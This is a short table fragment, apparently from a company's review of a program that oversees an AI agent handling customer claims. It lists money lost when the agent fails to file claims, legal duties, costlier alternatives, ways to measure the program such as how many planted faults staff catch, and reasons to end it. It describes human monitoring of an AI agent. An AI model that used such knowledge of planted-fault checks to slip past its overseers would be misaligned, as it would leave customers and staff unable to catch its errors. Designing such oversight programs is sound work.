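| Harm to others | Customers lose about $200,000 a month in claims that the agent fails to file; the company owes this money |
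| Legal and contractual duties | Notice of data breaches; the company's lawyers confirm whether any AI Act duties apply |
| Alternatives | Longer testing and slower releases, which cost more than they would save after the restrictions |
| How to judge it next year | The share of planted faults that staff catch, response times in drills, and decisions that findings changed |
| Reasons to cut it | Staff miss most planted faults, managers do not act on confirmed warnings, or a cheaper safeguard makes the program unnecessary |
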